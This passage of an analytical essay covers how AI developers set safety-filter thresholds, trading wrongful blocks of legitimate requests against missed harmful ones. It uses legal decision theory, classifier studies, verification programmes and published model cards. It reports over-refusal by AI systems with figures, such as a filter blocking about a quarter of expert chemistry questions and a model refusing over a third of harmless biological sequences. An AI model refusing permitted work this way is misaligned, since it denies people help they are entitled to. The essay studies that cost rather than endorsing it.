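Kaplow discusses a related difficulty with political cases. If a government might prosecute its opponents on weak evidence, courts may need a very demanding standard of proof, because stifling opposition does unusual damage to society. But corruption cases can look much like political ones, and the same standard would make it harder to convict corrupt officials. Similarly, a company that loosens its filter for political writing would also let through some material meant for harassing a politician. With *M* at 2, loosening the filter is still worthwhile unless that material leads to violence.

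### What a cap on false positives would cost

A developer could instead promise that its filter will wrongly block no more than, say, 1% of legitimate requests in any genre. Users would understand this more easily than a ratio that weighs wrongful blocks against misses, and it would protect small genres that barely affect the average. In satire, the filter would miss more outputs it should block, but those misses do little harm.

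Raising the threshold would let through more harmful requests in chemistry. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level test. If the scores of legitimate and harmful requests form two bell curves whose centres are three standard deviations apart, a threshold that wrongly blocks 26% of legitimate requests would catch about 99% of harmful ones. Raising the threshold until it wrongly blocks only 1% would reduce the share of harmful requests caught to about 75%.

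Whether the cap is worthwhile again depends on *M*. Among 100,000 expert chemistry requests, 10 of them harmful, the cap would prevent about 25,000 wrong blocks and add about 2.4 misses. With *F* at 4, the benefit is about 100,000. The harm from the extra misses is 24,000 if *M* is 10,000 and 240,000 if *M* is 100,000. The benefit and harm are equal when *M* is a little over 40,000, so the cap is worthwhile only below that value.

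A cap for each social group can also weaken the filter's protection for a group that needs it. In the audit by Hartmann and colleagues, Google's service flagged at least 185 of 200 harmless texts about Jewish people. Under a 5% cap, it could have flagged at most 10. Raising the threshold enough to meet that cap would have let through a lot of antisemitic abuse, unless the service's highest scores separated hateful texts from harmless ones much better than its flags did. The cap would still be useful as a warning that the classifier isn't good enough to use on such texts.

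Kaplow raises a similar objection to making mistaken convictions and mistaken acquittals equally likely. If a court can't reduce its mistaken acquittals, it can only equalise the rates by convicting more innocent people. A company that promised equal false-positive rates for every group could likewise keep its promise by blocking more harmless requests from the groups it now treats best. A maximum false-positive rate would not require the company to block anyone more often.

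### Changing something other than the threshold

A better classifier is the only change that can reduce false positives and misses together. *BioFirewall (2026)* compared how often Claude models declined to screen biological sequences, some of which coded for toxins:

| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
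| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | almost 0% |

The difference in toxin refusals between Sonnet and Opus could be chance, but the difference in refusals of harmless sequences is far too large to be. If Sonnet's judgments followed bell curves like those in the chemistry example, making it lenient enough to refuse as few harmless sequences as Opus would have reduced its toxin refusals to about 40%. Opus refused 76% of toxins, so it seems to have been much better at telling toxins from harmless sequences. These are refusals by the models themselves, not scores from a separate filter, but the arithmetic is the same.

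Separating harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately takes time and computing power. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers generally made fewer mistakes on chemistry questions at the same level of resistance to attack. Another approach is to have a model read the written policy each time it judges a request. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, OpenAI uses such a system internally because it can update a policy faster than it can retrain a classifier. New models often launch with stricter policies, so faster updates could shorten the time users spend under the strictest version.

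A fallback makes each false positive less harmful. If the weaker model's answer is 80% as useful and nobody gives up asking, *F* falls to 0.2. This lowers the cut-off from 0.0001 to 0.00002 when *M* is 10,000, so a company that follows the rule will block more. Users may still be better off overall, but the biologist who needs the stronger model will meet more blocks than before. If the fallback model can give harmful users the help they want, the block prevents less harm.

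Clear notices could reduce the part of *F* that comes from later behaviour. If naming the category that caused the block reduces the number of abandoned requests from three to one, *F* falls from 4 to 2. The company doesn't have to let anything more through, although attackers also learn a little from the notice. The experiments so far measured how people rated refusals, so the effect on later requests is still a guess.

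An appeal can recover the lost answer, but only if the user cares enough to file one. If appealing takes as much effort as three useful answers are worth, nobody will appeal over a half-formed joke, which is the kind of request people give up first. Appeals are more useful as a source of corrected labels for retraining the classifier, though those labels would overrepresent valuable requests and persistent users.

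Penalties have the opposite effect. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced warnings in ChatGPT for people who appear to be looking for child sexual abuse material. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the company will also remove the flagged conversation and pause the account for 24 hours, with longer restrictions or closure for repeated violations. Few harms justify a larger *M*. Still, someone wrongly suspended who would have made 30 other requests that day loses 31 answers instead of one, and may worry about their account for months. A suspension should therefore require stronger evidence than a block, unless the suspension prevents much more harm.

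### Verified access and who applies for it

Companies can also ask people who need dangerous-looking answers to prove who they are. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to its models, including Mythos, with more permissive biology safeguards. In theory this is the best remedy for a virologist, since it uses information about the person that isn't in the request.

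However, requiring an application has its own chilling effect. Kaplow points out that when applying for a permit is burdensome, people apply only if they expect a large enough benefit, which discourages harmless applicants as well as harmful ones. Suppose the burden of applying is equivalent to losing 20 useful answers, and 80% of applications succeed. Only people who would gain more than 25 useful answers from access will apply. A toxicologist who would gain 500 will apply, but a novelist who needs help with two scenes, each worth 10 answers, won't.

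techtipsy, who turned to an open-weight model rather than accept the wait and paperwork of Anthropic's cybersecurity programme, also objected that Anthropic might still say no. The wait alone can make approval worthless to someone who has to fix a security hole today. People without a passport or an employer to vouch for them may find the costs higher still, and a company that counts only completed applications won't see any of them. It could at least count how many people open the form and don't finish it.

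Verification is also weaker against the people Anthropic worries about most, because a state weapons programme can give its scientists real credentials that an impulsive loner probably couldn't get. Checks on what approved users do with their access are therefore still necessary, and may make some honest users cautious again.

People who don't apply for verified accounts could end up worse off. If one in 10,000 biology requests is harmful and professionals move 6,000 of the legitimate ones to verified accounts, the chance that a remaining request is harmful rises to 1 in 4,000. The average *F* of the remaining requests also falls, because the most valuable legitimate ones have moved. Both changes favour a stricter filter for everyone else, including students and curious readers.

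For political satire, verification would probably do more harm than good. Satirists in a restrictive country would have to give their names to a company that their government could pressure, creating a list like the register of readers in *Lamont*. The misses that verification prevented would mostly be rude poems, which do little harm.

### What developers publish about their choice

To judge a threshold, an outsider needs to know how many harmful requests the filter catches and how many legitimate ones it blocks at that setting, which engineers call its operating point. Anthropic has published some of these figures for its constitutional classifiers. Sharma and colleagues were unusually candid in reporting that the filter might block one in four expert chemistry questions, because readers could not have inferred this from the small increase in refusals across all traffic.

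Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of the system on how much computation they used, how often they refused live traffic, and how many serious weaknesses paid attackers found per thousand attempts. They measured refusals in the first week after each version went live, so users were less likely to have adapted to it, though many would have adapted to earlier versions. The attackers' success rate is a reasonable way to rank the versions, but it isn't a miss rate for ordinary traffic, where most harmful users are less skilled. We therefore can't combine it with the refusal figures to calculate how many legitimate requests Anthropic blocks for each harmful one it stops.

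OpenAI went further for one narrow tool, a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. It released the classifier in November 2026 with a model card, a document that describes how a model was built and how well it works. The card has sections on how the company selected the version it launched, precision in live use, and performance across demographic groups (OpenAI, 2026). Because the tool checks images rather than written requests, the card is an example of how text filters could be documented, not evidence about them.

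Newsroom America reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer uploaded images than the existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were also about twice as likely to show abuse. This follows from the first figure, because finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes each flag 1.9 times as likely to be correct. A better classifier should achieve this, whereas raising the old tool's threshold would normally have made it miss some of the abusive images it had been catching.

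Two companies that used the classifier early reported very different results. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as new abuse material, while at invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Confirmed images and bans are different measures, and the companies have different users, so neither figure predicts what a third company would see. That company would have to test the classifier on its own traffic.

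In *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) argue that such details help organisations decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers. The card also showed that the main signal detected only about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. Lowering the threshold for everyone would find more of the missed images but also produce more false flags. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause of the gap and show improvement. They note that other developers of such tools don't publish model cards, partly for fear of criticism or liability, so nobody can tell whether their tools are better or worse.

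A developer of text filters could show how it weighs misses against false positives by publishing results at two or three neighbouring thresholds. In the worked example at the start, a lower threshold blocked four more harmful requests and 19,998 more legitimate ones. A company that chose it would be treating one miss as at least as bad as about 5,000 false positives. If each false positive also leads the user to abandon three other requests, the company would be treating one miss as at least as bad as losing about 20,000 useful answers. People could then argue about whether that is reasonable for malware, or for less dangerous content, without seeing any prompts.
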